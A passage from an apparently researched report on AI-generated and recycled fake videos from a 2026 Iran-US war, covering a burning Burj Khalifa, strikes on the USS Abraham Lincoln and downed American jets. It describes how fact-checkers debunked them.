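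The strongest evidence that no such fire took place is the condition of the real tower. Tereszcuk found Reuters photographs showing it undamaged after the Iranian attacks. She also searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no report of missiles hitting it. A Getty photograph in The New York Sun's *Silence Is the Law* (2026) shows the tower on the Dubai skyline on 5 March, partly hidden by clouds. A fire the size of the one in the clip would have left black marks and broken panels that crews could not have repaired in three days.

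### The request that a paying account ignored

Copeland reported in the first week or so of the war that the flames clip had drawn tens of millions of views, but he did not name an account or break the figure down by platform. He was probably describing the clip from @MojtabaSpoof, because the dates match and his description of the burning tower and the crowd fits. Anand recorded more than 800,000 views for the parody account's post, so most of the total must have come from copies or from views the post gained after Anand looked at it.

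Bier asked an account with a paid premium subscription to X to label its video of the burning tower as AI. The account ignored him, according to the AFP report *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. The post stayed online and passed two million views, although X had already announced penalties for unlabelled AI-generated war videos.

AFP did not name the account. It may have been @MojtabaSpoof, which had a blue tick and already had a large audience for the clip, but other paying accounts could have posted the same video. A parodist might have refused because they thought a label was unnecessary or would ruin the joke, but someone who presented the clip as news would have no such excuse. The video stayed unlabelled despite Bier's request, so viewers had to rely on a Community Note, a fact-check or their own judgement.

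### The missile, the jets and the collapse

In the missile clip, a rocket hits the Burj Khalifa and causes a massive explosion. Bram Vandendriessche examined it for VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, and the EBU summarised his findings. He wrote that the debris and the smoke "look like something out of a cartoon" and that everything in the video has less detail than it would in reality. He concluded that a slightly older AI model had generated it. The lack of detail supports this but isn't enough to identify the program, because newer generators can also produce crude video at lower-quality settings.

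*Viral Video of Missile Attack on Burj Khalifa is AI-Generated*, by the Indian fact-checking organisation DFRAC, examines a video of a missile attack followed by a fire. The description is too short to show whether this is the missile clip, the flames clip with a different caption or another video. Besides using Hive, DFRAC contacted two people living in Dubai, Maaz Ahmad and Naushad Ansari, who both said they had neither seen nor heard of an attack on the tower or a fire in it. Two people in a city of about four million could miss a small incident, but they would be unlikely to miss a fire that engulfed its tallest building. DFRAC also cited an Economic Times report in which officials said that nobody had attacked the tower.

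In the jets clip, two aircraft fly past, then blasts sound in the distance and fire and smoke rise, but no attack on the tower itself is shown. Sharon (2026) examined it on 2 March in *Explosions near Dubai’s Burj Khalifa?*, another NewsMeter check. An X user had posted it with a caption about Iranian missiles and people "running helter-skelter", then deleted the post. Sharon noticed that the hands of the person filming are distorted. Hive put the probability of AI generation at 99.7% and Sightengine at 99%.

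The Quint checked a video that users said showed Iran attacking American bases near the Burj Khalifa. In *AI-Generated Clip Viral as Iran Attacking US Bases Near Burj Khalifa*, Mehrotra pointed to a distorted hand in the first frames, so this may be the same clip as the one with the jets. The caption was implausible anyway, because the US-linked sites in Dubai (the port of Jebel Ali and Al Minhad Air Base) are far from the tower. The jets are also doubtful, since the Emirati figures for the first day of attacks include missiles and drones but no piloted Iranian aircraft.

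The collapse clip was online before the parodist posted the burning tower. A Facebook user shared it on 1 March in a video with a Filipino caption about damage in Dubai and the suffering of people in Iran. The collapse was the first of three scenes, followed by panicking Iranians and a missile attack on military trucks in a desert. The Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files examined all three scenes in *Video of Burj Khalifa collapsing, Iran missile attack AI-GENERATED* (2026).

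In the first scene, the tower tilts and falls in one piece. A real skyscraper would break apart long before it was lying on its side, because its frame is designed to carry weight straight down. No dust or debris appears as the tower tilts, and the surrounding city looks undisturbed. In the second scene, a woman holding a phone seems to have no face, and some of the supposed Iranian flags are partly blue, although Iran's flag is green, white and red.

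Hive gave the video as a whole a 99.8% score for AI generation. That score could not show whether all three scenes were AI-generated, but VERA Files found separate errors in each. When VERA Files published its check on 3 March, the post had about 2,000 reactions and 679 shares. The video is the easiest of the four to disprove, because any later photograph would show the tower undamaged.

### What Iranian attacks damaged in Dubai

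Iran did hit Dubai on 28 February. DW lists damage at Dubai International Airport, a fire at the Burj Al Arab hotel and another outside the Fairmont hotel on Palm Jumeirah, an artificial island. The Emirati authorities said they had destroyed nearly all the incoming missiles and drones, and that falling debris had caused most of the incidents and injuries. Mehrotra reported that debris killed one person in Abu Dhabi.

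The real fire at the Burj Al Arab probably made the fake Burj Khalifa videos more believable. "Burj" is Arabic for "tower", and people outside Dubai can easily confuse the two landmarks. The Burj Al Arab is a sail-shaped hotel about 321 metres high, and the Burj Khalifa is an inland skyscraper more than twice as tall. Videos filmed from the ground showed flames and smoke at the hotel's base, according to Dezeen's *Dubai landmark Burj Al Arab skyscraper damaged by Iranian strikes*. The Dubai Media Office said that debris from an intercepted drone had caused "a minor fire" on the outer facade and that it had received no reports of injuries. There was also a fake video of the hotel, a digitally made clip that fact-checkers tested for SynthID in Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Burj Al Arab In Jumeirah Burning* (2026).

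Some posts mixed true and false claims about Dubai landmarks. An X account called Syrian Girl posted videos and images that supposedly showed the Burj Khalifa, the Burj Al Arab and Palm Jumeirah on fire. AAP found that Iranian attacks had damaged the Burj Al Arab and Palm Jumeirah, but found no credible evidence of damage to the Burj Khalifa. Officials had confirmed the damage to the Burj Al Arab, so a reader who checked that claim first might have believed the rest.

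An official acknowledged "minor damage" at Dubai's airport after an Iranian strike. On 3 March, an X user posted a video of a burning plane and terminal with the caption "Dubai Airport boom boom". The Lead Stories check *Video Does NOT Show Burning Plane, Airport Terminal In Dubai* (Payne, 2026) reported that a detector had rated the video 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. As in Tel Aviv, real news reports could seem to confirm the fake, because a strike had hit a terminal.

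Real smoke also rose near the Burj Khalifa, which VERA Files attributed to air defences intercepting weapons over the downtown district. A genuine-looking clip of this smoke had gone viral by 1 March, and an Indian news channel ran it under the headline *Burj Khalifa attacked by Iran?* (2026). The Indian news site Oneindia quoted a post that went further, saying that a drone had hit the tower and that Iran had also struck the Dubai Mall next door.

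Reports disagree about whether the authorities evacuated the tower. VERA Files wrote that they did so as a precaution, and Middle East Eye also reported an evacuation, in a passage quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz. Oneindia said that the building was not evacuated, that its usual light shows went ahead and that no official had backed the evacuation reports. Its evidence included a post by Ahmed Sharif, an Emirati political analyst. The disagreement does not affect the verdict on the videos, since an evacuation is a normal response to nearby explosions, even without a fire.

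### How limits on filming helped the fakes

Part of the difficulty was legal. A 2021 Emirati law on rumours and cybercrime makes it an offence to publish or share material that contradicts official statements, according to *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), a joint statement by press-freedom groups published by the Committee to Protect Journalists. On 28 February, prosecutors warned residents not to share rumours or material from unknown sources. On 3 March, the state security department banned photographing or circulating "unconfirmed or fabricated content", according to Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026). On 6 March, the attorney general warned against filming places where projectiles or debris had fallen, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026).

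The warnings immediately affected some of Dubai's many influencers, who have large foreign audiences and were among the people best placed to show what was happening. One German influencer, Nathalie Bleicher-Woth, told her followers that she did not know what she was allowed to say, and another, Zara Secret, said she had to delete everything. DW reported that others posted near-identical videos about how safe they felt. Viewers abroad then had to choose between dramatic fakes and cheerful messages that many suspected were paid propaganda.

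The attorney general argued that publishing clips of attacks, "whether real or fabricated", could cause confusion, help hostile media and reveal the country's air defences. The last concern is reasonable, because film of an interception can help an enemy locate those defences. But the authorities applied the rules broadly. Gulf News' *Major offences that could get one year jail and Dh100,000 fine* reports that of 25 people whose arrests the attorney general announced on 15 March, 12 were accused of publishing authentic clips of attacks and interceptions, seven of publishing AI-generated or recycled footage, and six of glorifying a hostile state.

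Early in the war, news agencies published photographs of smoke over Dubai's airport and damaged offices in its financial centre. Original photographs of the damage stopped appearing after state media reported a journalist's arrest on 17 March, according to Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* (2026). An Emirati foreign ministry official told Semafor that journalists could work freely within the law but needed permits to film.

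The timing limits how much the restrictions can explain. When the flames clip appeared on 2 March, real photographs and videos from Dubai were still available, and the specific warning about filming damage came four days later. Fear of the existing law may have kept some residents from posting, but nobody has measured how many. The Burj Khalifa clips were also more spectacular than a small facade fire, so they would probably have spread even if everyone in Dubai had been free to film. The restrictions are a stronger explanation for the following weeks, when real pictures became scarce. In mid-March, a TikTok search for Dubai still readily produced AI-generated scenes of destruction, according to Asia Business Daily's *“Wow, I Visited There Last Vacation”… Dubai in Flames*.

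People who shared false videos could also use the restrictions to explain the lack of other footage. One viral clip supposedly showed smoke pouring from a "CIA headquarters" in Dubai after an Iranian strike. An account that often posts disinformation added that the Emirati authorities were arresting anyone who shared it. Gizmodo found that the footage was from 2015. The claim about arrests was false, but it sounded plausible because the UAE did arrest people for sharing war videos, and it made the lack of other footage look like proof of a cover-up.

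Amnesty International found that by 8 April the Emirati authorities had announced the arrest or detention of at least 375 people over war-related content. Some were accused of circulating AI-generated scenes of "strikes on prominent landmarks", according to The National's *UAE arrests 35 people for publishing misleading videos amid Iran attacks* (2026). The official descriptions did not name the landmarks, so it is not known whether any of the Burj Khalifa clips led to an arrest.

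## Missile hits on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln

By 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were claiming that their ballistic missiles had hit the USS Abraham Lincoln. US Central Command, which commands American forces in the Middle East, denied it on X that day, saying the missiles "didn't even come close" and that the carrier was still launching aircraft. On 2 March it denied a bigger claim, that Iran had sunk an American carrier, and added that the only carrier hit so far was Iranian. This was the Shahid Bagheri, a drone carrier that US forces had attacked within hours of starting the war. Malashenko, who examined the rumour for Lead Stories, reproduced both Central Command statements.

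On 14 March an Iranian armed forces spokesman said that Iran had "neutralized" the carrier, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). The Guards also said their cruise missiles had forced it to change position, and by 27 March they were claiming a second strike, as Sharon reported for NewsMeter. A picture of an undamaged ship can disprove a sinking but not a change of position, because a carrier at sea moves all the time.

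There is good evidence that the Lincoln survived. Central Command published a photograph of the ship from 28 February and a video from 1 March, and neither showed the damage in the viral clips. Readers relied on Central Command, a party to the war, for the dates. But the ship still had a crew in August, when the US military disputed reports of a mental health crisis on board, according to Euronews' *US pushes back on mental health crisis reports on USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026).

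On 11 March the Turkish fact-checking site Malumatfuruş published a collection of pictures and videos said to show strikes on a US carrier, *ABD'ye Ait Uçak Gemisinin Vurulduğu İddiasıyla Paylaşılan Görüntüler* (2026). All were old, unrelated, AI-generated or from war games. Four clips came up repeatedly in fact-checks that month. Two seem to be AI-generated, one may come from a video game, and one is real film of a different ship.

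### The clip marked "96_W6"

The most viewed of the four videos appears to show smoke and fire pouring from the carrier. An X user posted it on 1 March, claiming that Iranian missiles had sunk the Lincoln in the Persian Gulf. The post had 8 million views by midday on 2 March, according to Tuquero's PolitiFact fact-check, *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026). That is about twice as many as the best-known post of the Tel Aviv skyline clip.

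Copies of the clip carried the Instagram logo and the username "96_W6", which would normally lead to the first upload, but the account was no longer available. Malashenko, who examined an X post with the same wording, found an earlier copy on TikTok. A tool from the investigative group Bellingcat that extracts the time of a TikTok post dated this copy to 28 February. It was less tightly cropped, with red bands above and below the picture and Arabic text stating that Iran had bombed an American carrier in the Red Sea. Its last seconds showed a watermark from a different account, which had no public posts.

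The search for the video's source ended at two accounts with no visible content, and nobody has reported an AI label or a statement by the maker. The TikTok caption placed the burning ship in the Red Sea, while the X post placed it in the Persian Gulf. News reports placed the real Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. Someone who copied the clip either changed the location or never knew it.

### PolitiFact's comparison of the deck

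With no first upload to rely on, Tuquero compared the flight deck in the clip with the real ship's. Associated Press photographs of the Lincoln show empty deck on both sides of the painted lines that mark the landing strip, but the clip shows empty deck on only one side.

Tuquero ruled out an explosion as the cause of the missing part of the deck because the edge of the ship in the clip is clean. A missile that removed a long strip of steel would have left a ragged edge and wreckage.

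PolitiFact listed one photograph of the carrier from May 2019 and another from 22 January 2026, about five weeks before the war. The later one makes it very unlikely that the Navy had changed the deck since then, and the earlier one suggests that the layout had been stable for years.

PolitiFact published a frame from the clip beside the photographs, with the runway lines marked in red and the empty spaces in green. Readers can check the comparison themselves without a detector or any knowledge of ships. They can also judge the method's main weakness, that a low camera angle can hide the far edge of a deck.

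The mismatch shows that the ship is not the Lincoln, but a video game modeller could also paint the lines in the wrong place, so it doesn't show how the clip was made. The aircraft are better evidence of that. Tuquero noted that planes on the water had unrealistic shapes. Malashenko noticed that what looks like a group of planes on deck from a distance later turns into an unrecognisable mass with fused wings.

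Malashenko nevertheless thought the clip might be game footage, though she could not rule out AI. It was blurry, like earlier propaganda clips from the military simulation game Arma 3. Uploaders of those clips reduce the quality to hide details that would reveal the footage came from a game. In a first check, Tuquero called the clip fake without naming a technique. PolitiFact later used it as an example of AI-generated imagery in a guide to war fakes.

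The video is more likely AI-generated than taken from a game, because objects often merge in generated video, while planes in a game keep their shape. The poor picture quality makes this less certain.

The Independent, a British newspaper, similarly checked a carrier clip with nearly four million views. It compared the runway markings with satellite images and also found the sound unnatural. This may well be the 96_W6 clip, since the markings were wrong in both. The lower view count doesn't rule that out, because each copy of a video has its own count. But several fake carrier videos were circulating, so a shared subject and similar errors don't prove that the two clips are the same. If they are, the satellite images provide a second, independent reference for checking the deck.

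### Witnesses and a carrier's defences

Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, told Tuquero that people on the carrier and nearby ships would have seen a real attack. No witnesses had come forward. Malashenko found no sharper copy of the clip and no footage from another angle.

The lack of other videos is weaker evidence against a strike at sea, because few civilians are near a warship and a navy can restrict what its sailors post. Deaths are much harder to hide, and Malashenko pointed out that the Lincoln has a crew of at least 3,000, so its sinking would probably have killed many people. By the end of the war's third day, the United States had reported six military deaths in total.

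Farley said that sinking a carrier would be "extremely difficult" because it has several layers of defence against ballistic missiles, including escort ships and short-range weapons. Malumatfuruş described five layers:

- Early-warning aircraft search for enemy ships and planes hundreds of miles away, and the carrier's fighters try to destroy them before they can fire.
- Destroyers and cruisers sailing with the carrier share their radar data and launch long-range interceptors at missiles already in flight.
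- Jammers confuse the missile's radar, and decoys imitate the radar signal of a large ship so that the missile flies into the sea.
- The carrier fires its own short-range missiles at anything that gets through.
- An automatic gun, firing 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, shoots at a missile one or two kilometres from the ship.

These defences make a successful attack unlikely, but they are weak evidence that any particular video is fake, because the same argument would apply to genuine footage of a missile that got through. The argument is also stronger against the claim that Iran sank the carrier than against the claim that a missile damaged it.

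### The clip from June 2025

On 1 March, another X user posted a 13-second clip of a burning ship and wrote that four ballistic missiles "were enough for it". In the Lead Stories check *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, Duke (2026) found the same video in a post from 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war. The Arabic caption on that post presented it as Iran's first response against an American carrier in the Red Sea.

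The date is enough to disprove the 2026 caption, and other teams confirmed the date. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, found that the post Duke had used was no longer on Facebook, although an archived copy survived. It searched for the caption and found other Facebook posts with the same footage, dated 23 and 24 June. The Associated Press, in a fact-check carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, also traced a video of a burning ship to a Facebook post from that month.

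The clip's source is less certain. The headline of Duke's article called it an "old game video", and he wrote that it appeared to come from Arma 3, but he later said in the article that Lead Stories could not conclusively determine the source and that Arma 3 was one possibility. Soch Fact Check could not confirm the game either.

Arma 3 is a plausible source because its players can add their own ships, weapons and landscapes. The basic game is set in a fictional war in 2035, but modified versions can imitate almost any conflict. These modifications also make a matching scene hard to find, since an investigator may need the exact modification as well as the game. Nobody has published a matching scene from Arma 3, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that the video is probably game footage.

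The clip had a smaller known audience than the 96_W6 video. Soch Fact Check found at least seven Facebook posts of it from the 2026 war, the three most viewed of which had about 12,800 views in total, but gave no figures for X. One X user spread the rumour by sharing a clip of the burning carrier, while warning that nobody could verify it.

### An experiment from August 2025

On 27 March Sharon examined a clip of smoke and fire on a carrier, which Instagram users had captioned as a hit by Iranian ballistic missiles. A reverse image search led her to an Instagram post of 27 August 2025 by Nakroos, an account that advertises AI-made commercials, short films and animations.

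The maker's original caption said that the "aircraft ship" had crashed in the middle of nowhere and that the shot looked "super realistic" but was "10000% ai generated". The maker described it as an experiment in creating imaginary disasters, promised hundreds more, and said they did not want to lie to their followers. The caption did not mention Iran or a missile, and other people added both after the war began.

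Sharon also thought the smoke looked unnatural, and Hive gave the clip a 99.9% probability of containing AI-generated or deepfake content. These findings add little to the creator's own statement on a post published six months before the war.

AFP probably found the same clip. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*, a summary of several news reports, AFP matched a widely shared video of the burning carrier to an Instagram post from August 2025 that used Veo 2, an older version of Google's video generator. The month, platform and subject are the same, but the summary does not name the account.

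A different clip of a burning carrier appeared on YouTube on 2 March with hashtags meant to attract viewers and no mention of Iran. Payne checked it for Lead Stories. The detection tool Hive scored it as 100% likely to be AI-generated, but Google's chatbot Gemini found no SynthID watermark. This suggests it was not the Veo clip, which should carry one. Gemini also described fighter jets that seemed to melt into the deck, which viewers can check for themselves.

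Someone also used Google's AI to make or alter a still image of the Lincoln on fire. Full Fact found a visible Gemini watermark and a SynthID watermark in it.

### The USS Bonhomme Richard fire

The fourth clip is authentic footage of the USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship that burned in July 2020 during maintenance at a naval base in San Diego. It has a flat deck for helicopters and jets, so people who don't know warships can easily mistake it for a carrier.

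A Threads user posted the footage on 1 March with an Urdu caption about a ballistic missile attack on the Lincoln. The post received more than 1,200 likes and 400 shares, according to Thai PBS's *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier*. Most commenters believed the claim, though some pointed out inconsistencies in the video. Thai PBS identified the fire with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool.

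Later in March the footage returned as a "leaked" video. By then a real confrontation had taken place near the carrier. Two American officials told CBS News that a Navy ship had fired its deck gun at an Iranian vessel and missed, and that a helicopter had then hit the vessel with two missiles. Fact Crescendo's *Old video of US navy ship fire falsely shared as Iranian attack* traced the 26-second clip to a video the US Navy had uploaded to YouTube on 14 July 2020. Alphonso (2026), in *2020 US Navy Ship Fire Shared As Iranian Attack On USS Lincoln*, identified the same fire for BOOM on 13 March. AFP found that the clip was a cropped version of the Navy's video, according to Particle.news.

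The supposedly leaked footage had therefore been on an official public channel for more than five years. Calling it "leaked" gave viewers a reason why no news organisation was showing it.

People had already shared footage of the Bonhomme Richard fire as an attack on the Lincoln during an earlier conflict, after claims that the Houthis in Yemen had hit the carrier. Full Fact debunked the footage in *Old video of burning US ship shared with incorrect claims*, and in *Arma 3 clips and old footage shared as attacks from Yemen* it found the same fire circulating with game footage. It also pointed out that a "6" is visible on the superstructure later in the clip, which matches the Bonhomme Richard's hull number, LHD 6, while the Lincoln, CVN 72, has a large "72".

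### What Donald Trump said he saw

Several news organisations reported that one of these fakes had reached the American president. On 15 March, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Iran had used AI to depict a successful attack on the Lincoln, and said that publications which spread the story should face treason charges. He did not name the reports he meant. Cai (2026) noted in the Reuters report *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* that Iranian state media had claimed a hit but that few Western outlets had picked up the claim.

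Trump gave a longer account the next day, at a White House meeting of the board of the Kennedy Center, a Washington arts venue. According to the official transcript, govinfo's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), he said that the Iranians "showed it on fire" and that he telephoned a general and asked, "What's with the Abraham Lincoln? It looks like it's burning down." He said the general replied that it was not burning and that nobody had fired a bullet at it. Trump said he then called the pictures "my first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it".

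Sky News concluded that the video had deceived Trump. In its analysis, which Q Radio published as *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, Sky said he had presumably seen the video on social media, and it questioned what sort of content he was "absorbing and believing". It also said the general had told him the footage was fake. In the transcript, the general says only that the ship is not burning, and Trump brings up AI himself.

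The only evidence for the episode is Trump's account. He didn't name the general, date the call or describe the footage well enough to identify it. If the story is accurate, he must have made the call before his Truth Social post of 15 March, in which he called the attack an AI fake. He could have seen any of the clips above, including the real film of the Bonhomme Richard.

Parts of the story are also doubtful. The general supposedly answered that nobody had fired at the ship, but Central Command said on 1 March that Iran had launched missiles and that they had missed by a long way. Trump may simply have retold the answer loosely. In the same remarks he said Iran's "kamikaze" boats did not exist, although Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden boats apparently attacking two tankers.

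If the call took place as he described it, Trump took the pictures seriously enough to ask whether one of his own carriers was on fire. This suggests that they alarmed or confused him. "Fooled" is a stronger claim, because he checked before acting and accepted the answer. Calling was a good way to check, but ordinary viewers could not do the same. Tuquero reported that three days later Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also cited fake footage of the burning Lincoln to support the administration's wider charge that Iran was waging war with AI fakes.

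### Later fakes and reposts

The next fake carrier video that Lead Stories examined exploited a real accident. On 12 March, a fire unrelated to combat broke out in the main laundry of the USS Gerald R. Ford, the other American carrier in the region, while it was in the Red Sea. On 22 March, George Galloway, a former British member of parliament, posted a video on X of supposed damage to the ship and joked, "Man that was some Laundry Room fire...", implying that the Navy was hiding something worse.

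Payne found SynthID in both the picture and the sound. The words "FOOTAGE RENDERED" were also visible in the bottom left corner. Galloway's followers could have read them without a special tool, but may not have known that "rendered" means a computer produced the picture.

On 12 April a Facebook user shared a video of another burning ship, which resembled the Ford, claiming it was an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz. SeeCheck's *Video Allegedly Showing Fire on a U.S. Aircraft Carrier* identified the video as AI-generated, citing several errors found by the Spanish fact-checker Newtral.

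On 12 May, a Threads user posted a video of a burning warship with text that began "This is not Ai". The fire moved too smoothly, the water barely reacted to it, and parts of the ship and the aircraft flickered. Hive's score was 84.4%, lower than for most of the March clips. Payne noted that Iran had targeted three American destroyers earlier that month, the Truxtun, the Rafael Peralta and the Mason, but that Central Command said Iran had hit none of them.

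People used one clip to show attacks by both sides. On 28 May an X account called Netanyahu_News posted it as footage of an American strike on the Shahid Bagheri that had killed more than 100 Iranians. In the clip, the ship's radar tower explodes and the crew run in panic. The post had almost four million views when MEAWW's *Is the video showing a deadly US attack on an Iranian drone carrier real?* examined it. This is a different video from the one The Independent checked, which had a similar number of views.

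The US had attacked the Shahid Bagheri at the start of the war, and the BBC had reported on 4 March that it had sunk, so the post announced a new attack on a ship that had already sunk. X labelled the post "Made with AI". Payne spotted an American F/A-18 fighter on the deck and heard the crew speaking English with American accents. Hive rated the clip only 56.9% likely to be AI-generated, so the label and the errors in the clip were much better evidence than the detector's score.

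On 3 November another X user posted the same clip as breaking news, claiming that Iran had attacked an American carrier with missiles and drones about an hour earlier. The American jet and voices in the clip, which were evidence against the caption in May, were consistent with this new claim. Malashenko disproved it by pointing to the date of the earlier posts, and found no report of such an attack from news organisations or Central Command. A different detector, AI or Not, gave the blurry 14-second copy a score of 99% for AI generation. Iran had in fact tried to attack an American warship in September, but the ship escaped without casualties.

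Lead Stories had checked two other carrier fakes in the meantime. The first appeared on Threads on 24 July, a little over two weeks after heavy fighting resumed. Its caption discussed an Iranian warning about the Strait of Hormuz and did not mention an attack, so the false claim was only in the video. Payne noticed that the supposed carrier looked more like a Second World War battleship. Its American flag stayed stiff beside an explosion, as if pasted on. Hive's score was 99.8%, but the wrong type of ship was enough to disprove the video.

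The second video was a repost, shared on 7 September by an X user claiming that an Iranian attack on two carriers in the Sea of Oman had seriously injured dozens of Americans. An Instagram watermark led Payne to the original, which a Portuguese-language account had posted on 17 March. Hive gave that version a score of 100% for AI-generated content. The ship left no wake, the people on deck had little detail, and the narrator sounded like a text-to-speech program.

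The original caption described the images as "shocking" but unconfirmed. It mentioned experts' warnings about the number of AI-generated videos circulating during conflicts, but did not identify this clip as one of them. By September, the clip was being shared without the warning and with a claimed date, location and dozens of casualties.

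## Downed American warplanes

Iran first shot down a crewed American jet over its own territory on 3 April 2026, nearly five weeks into the war. AI-generated videos posted in March had already shown a stealth bomber on a truck in an Iranian street, a wrecked F-35 fighter and a field of ruined American jets. The quickest way to check these clips is to compare them with the dates of the real losses. This works less well for clips posted after the 3 April shootdown.

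### What the United States really lost

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged by early October, 49 of them drones. The service, which does research for members of Congress, relied on news reports and official statements, and warns that the number could change because some information may be classified. These are the losses that matter most for the fakes:

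| Date | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Three F-15E fighters | Kuwait shot them down by mistake |
| 12 March | One KC-135 tanker | It crashed in Iraq, killing all six crew |
| 19 March | One F-35A fighter | Iranian fire damaged it, but it landed safely |
| 3 April | One F-15E fighter | Iran shot it down over Iran |
| 3 April | One A-10 attack plane | It crashed after enemy fire hit it |
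| Early June | One Apache helicopter | Iran shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz |

Kuwait's air defences hit the three F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2026). A video from early March of an American fighter falling could therefore have been real, but it would have shown a jet hit by mistake by an ally over Kuwait.

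The F-35 made an emergency landing at an American base in the Middle East during a combat mission over Iran. CNN broke the story in Britzky and Liebermann's *US F-35 damaged by suspected Iranian fire makes emergency landing, sources say*, which cited two sources who believed Iranian fire had struck the jet. A Central Command spokesman confirmed the landing but not that Iran had hit the jet, and said the pilot was in stable condition and the incident was under investigation. Iranian state television quoted the Revolutionary Guards as saying they had badly damaged an F-35, according to AP's *U.S. fighter jet makes emergency landing after combat mission over Iran* (2026).

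The F-15E that came down on 3 April was the first crewed American jet known to have done so over enemy territory in this war, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Both crew members ejected. American forces rescued one that day and the other on 5 April, in a night operation involving dozens of aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Downed over Iran, A-10 Crashes in Region*. Between the two rescues, Iran promised a reward to anyone who turned in the "enemy pilot", Lee and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

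### The B-2 on a truck

At the start of March, the journalist Sulaiman Ahmed posted a video on X of a burning object falling near Mount Damavand in northern Iran. He did not say what the object was, but other users guessed that it was a B-2 stealth bomber, according to MEAWW. The United States used B-2s to bomb Iran, so people had some reason to wonder whether Iran had shot one down.

On 4 March a pro-Iranian account on X posted a clip of a damaged B-2 travelling by road, with a caption thanking Iran for showing that the United States was not what it boasted to be. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn recorded the caption in *Viral video of US B-2 bomber allegedly downed by Iran is AI-generated* (2026). A Threads post the next day said that Iran was parading the bomber through its streets and that America's prestige was "being buried". Dawn checked the clip because it had spread widely, but gave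 no view count. Nobody has reported finding the first upload.

The best evidence against the clip is the size of the aircraft. A real B-2 has a wingspan of 172 feet (52 metres), while the one on the truck is only about as wide as two motorway lanes, as Payne reported for Lead Stories. A lane is usually about 3.7 metres wide, so the aircraft in the clip has roughly a seventh of the correct wingspan. A real B-2 would have to be cut into pieces to fit down most city streets.

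Payne took this comparison from the chatbot Gemini, but anyone can check the size by comparing the aircraft with the truck and nearby traffic. Gemini's output also described the aircraft's position on the truck and the light on its surface as "floaty" beside the surroundings. Generated video can have this fault, but the claim is harder to test because the output did not identify a particular shadow or reflection.

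Gemini's response also included the argument that no military would drive a captured stealth aircraft through daytime traffic on an open truck. This is weak evidence because Iran has good reason to show off one. In 2011 it displayed a captured American RQ-170 stealth drone on state television.

Hive Moderation estimated a 97.1% probability of AI generation in Dawn's check and 100% in Payne's. Gemini found no SynthID watermark, so the maker probably did not use a Google generator.

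Dawn searched Iranian, American and international news for a report of a downed B-2 and found none. The lack of Iranian reports matters most, because Iran's state media would be very unlikely to ignore a captured B-2. When Iran shot down an F-15E in April, they published pictures of the wreckage the same day. The B-2 is also missing from the list of destroyed and damaged American equipment in Axios' *Iran war costs grow as key U.S. systems are knocked out* (1 April 2026), and from the Congressional Research Service's list six months later.

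Other fakes also showed B-2s. In the June 2025 war, a clip of a B-2 falling over Iran during the American raid on the Fordo nuclear site drew more than 70,000 views on a TikTok channel full of AI-generated videos, according to DW. Full Fact's *Image showing US B-2 supposedly 'shot down' by Iran is fake* (2026) examined a picture of Iranian soldiers leading three American servicemen away from a crashed bomber. The caption said Iran had captured the entire crew, but a B-2 normally has a crew of two.

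A later AI-generated clip showed a B-2 in flames over Bahrain. Thai PBS's *AI video claiming to show B-2 Spirit bomber heavily damaged* (2026) noted that Central Command's latest information about the bomber described airmen inspecting one before a flight on 29 March, and took this as a sign that the B-2 was still operating normally. However, an inspection in March cannot rule out a loss in April, and the October list is much better evidence that no B-2 was lost.

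### The F-35 with a true caption

Soon after the emergency landing, social media users posted a 15-second clip of a man shining a torch on a downed American fighter. The caption fairly summarized a CNN report, saying that Iran had hit an F-35 and that the jet had made an emergency landing at a Middle Eastern air base, "sources told CNN". The Quint checked that report and pointed out in *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as One of Iran Downing American F-35 Jet* that the real aircraft had landed successfully, while the one in the clip had crashed.

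As with the Tel Aviv skyline clip, a news search would have supported the caption but not the video. Reading the caption more closely would have raised doubts about the video, because a jet that lands at a guarded air base is unlikely to become a wreck that a stranger can inspect with a torch.

The Quint compared the aircraft with photographs on the website of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, and found differences but did not list them. Hive gave the clip a 99.9% probability of being AI-generated and suggested that it was made with Google's Veo. Google's software then detected the SynthID watermark in the picture and the sound.

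Finding the watermark in both the sound and the picture is stronger evidence than finding it in only one, since people can add artificial sound to real footage or edit a real picture with Google's tools. Veo can generate sound and picture together, so its output should contain the watermark in both. The clip is longer than Veo's eight-second limit, but its maker could have joined several clips or extended one.

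The clip's view count and first upload are unknown, as are those of a video of wrecked, abandoned American jets and military vehicles. The second video had almost the same caption, including the reference to CNN. Das (2026) examined it for BOOM on 24 March in *Video Of Destroyed, Abandoned US Fighter Jets Is AI-Generated*, and noticed that an aircraft with an American flag had an oddly shaped nose and wings, unlike those in Lockheed Martin's pictures of the F-35. A reverse image search found no reliable source for the footage.

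Hive again gave a score of 99%, and SynthID again appeared in both the sound and the picture. The Quint described a single downed jet and Das described several, but the captions and test results are so similar that both may have been describing the same video. The field of wrecks would have been a useful warning to viewers, since CNN's report was about one damaged aircraft.

Factnameh found another clip of burning fighter jets among videos exaggerating the damage in Israel. In *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, it pointed to the aircraft's unrealistic shapes, mismatched object sizes, and firefighters spraying water on undamaged areas.

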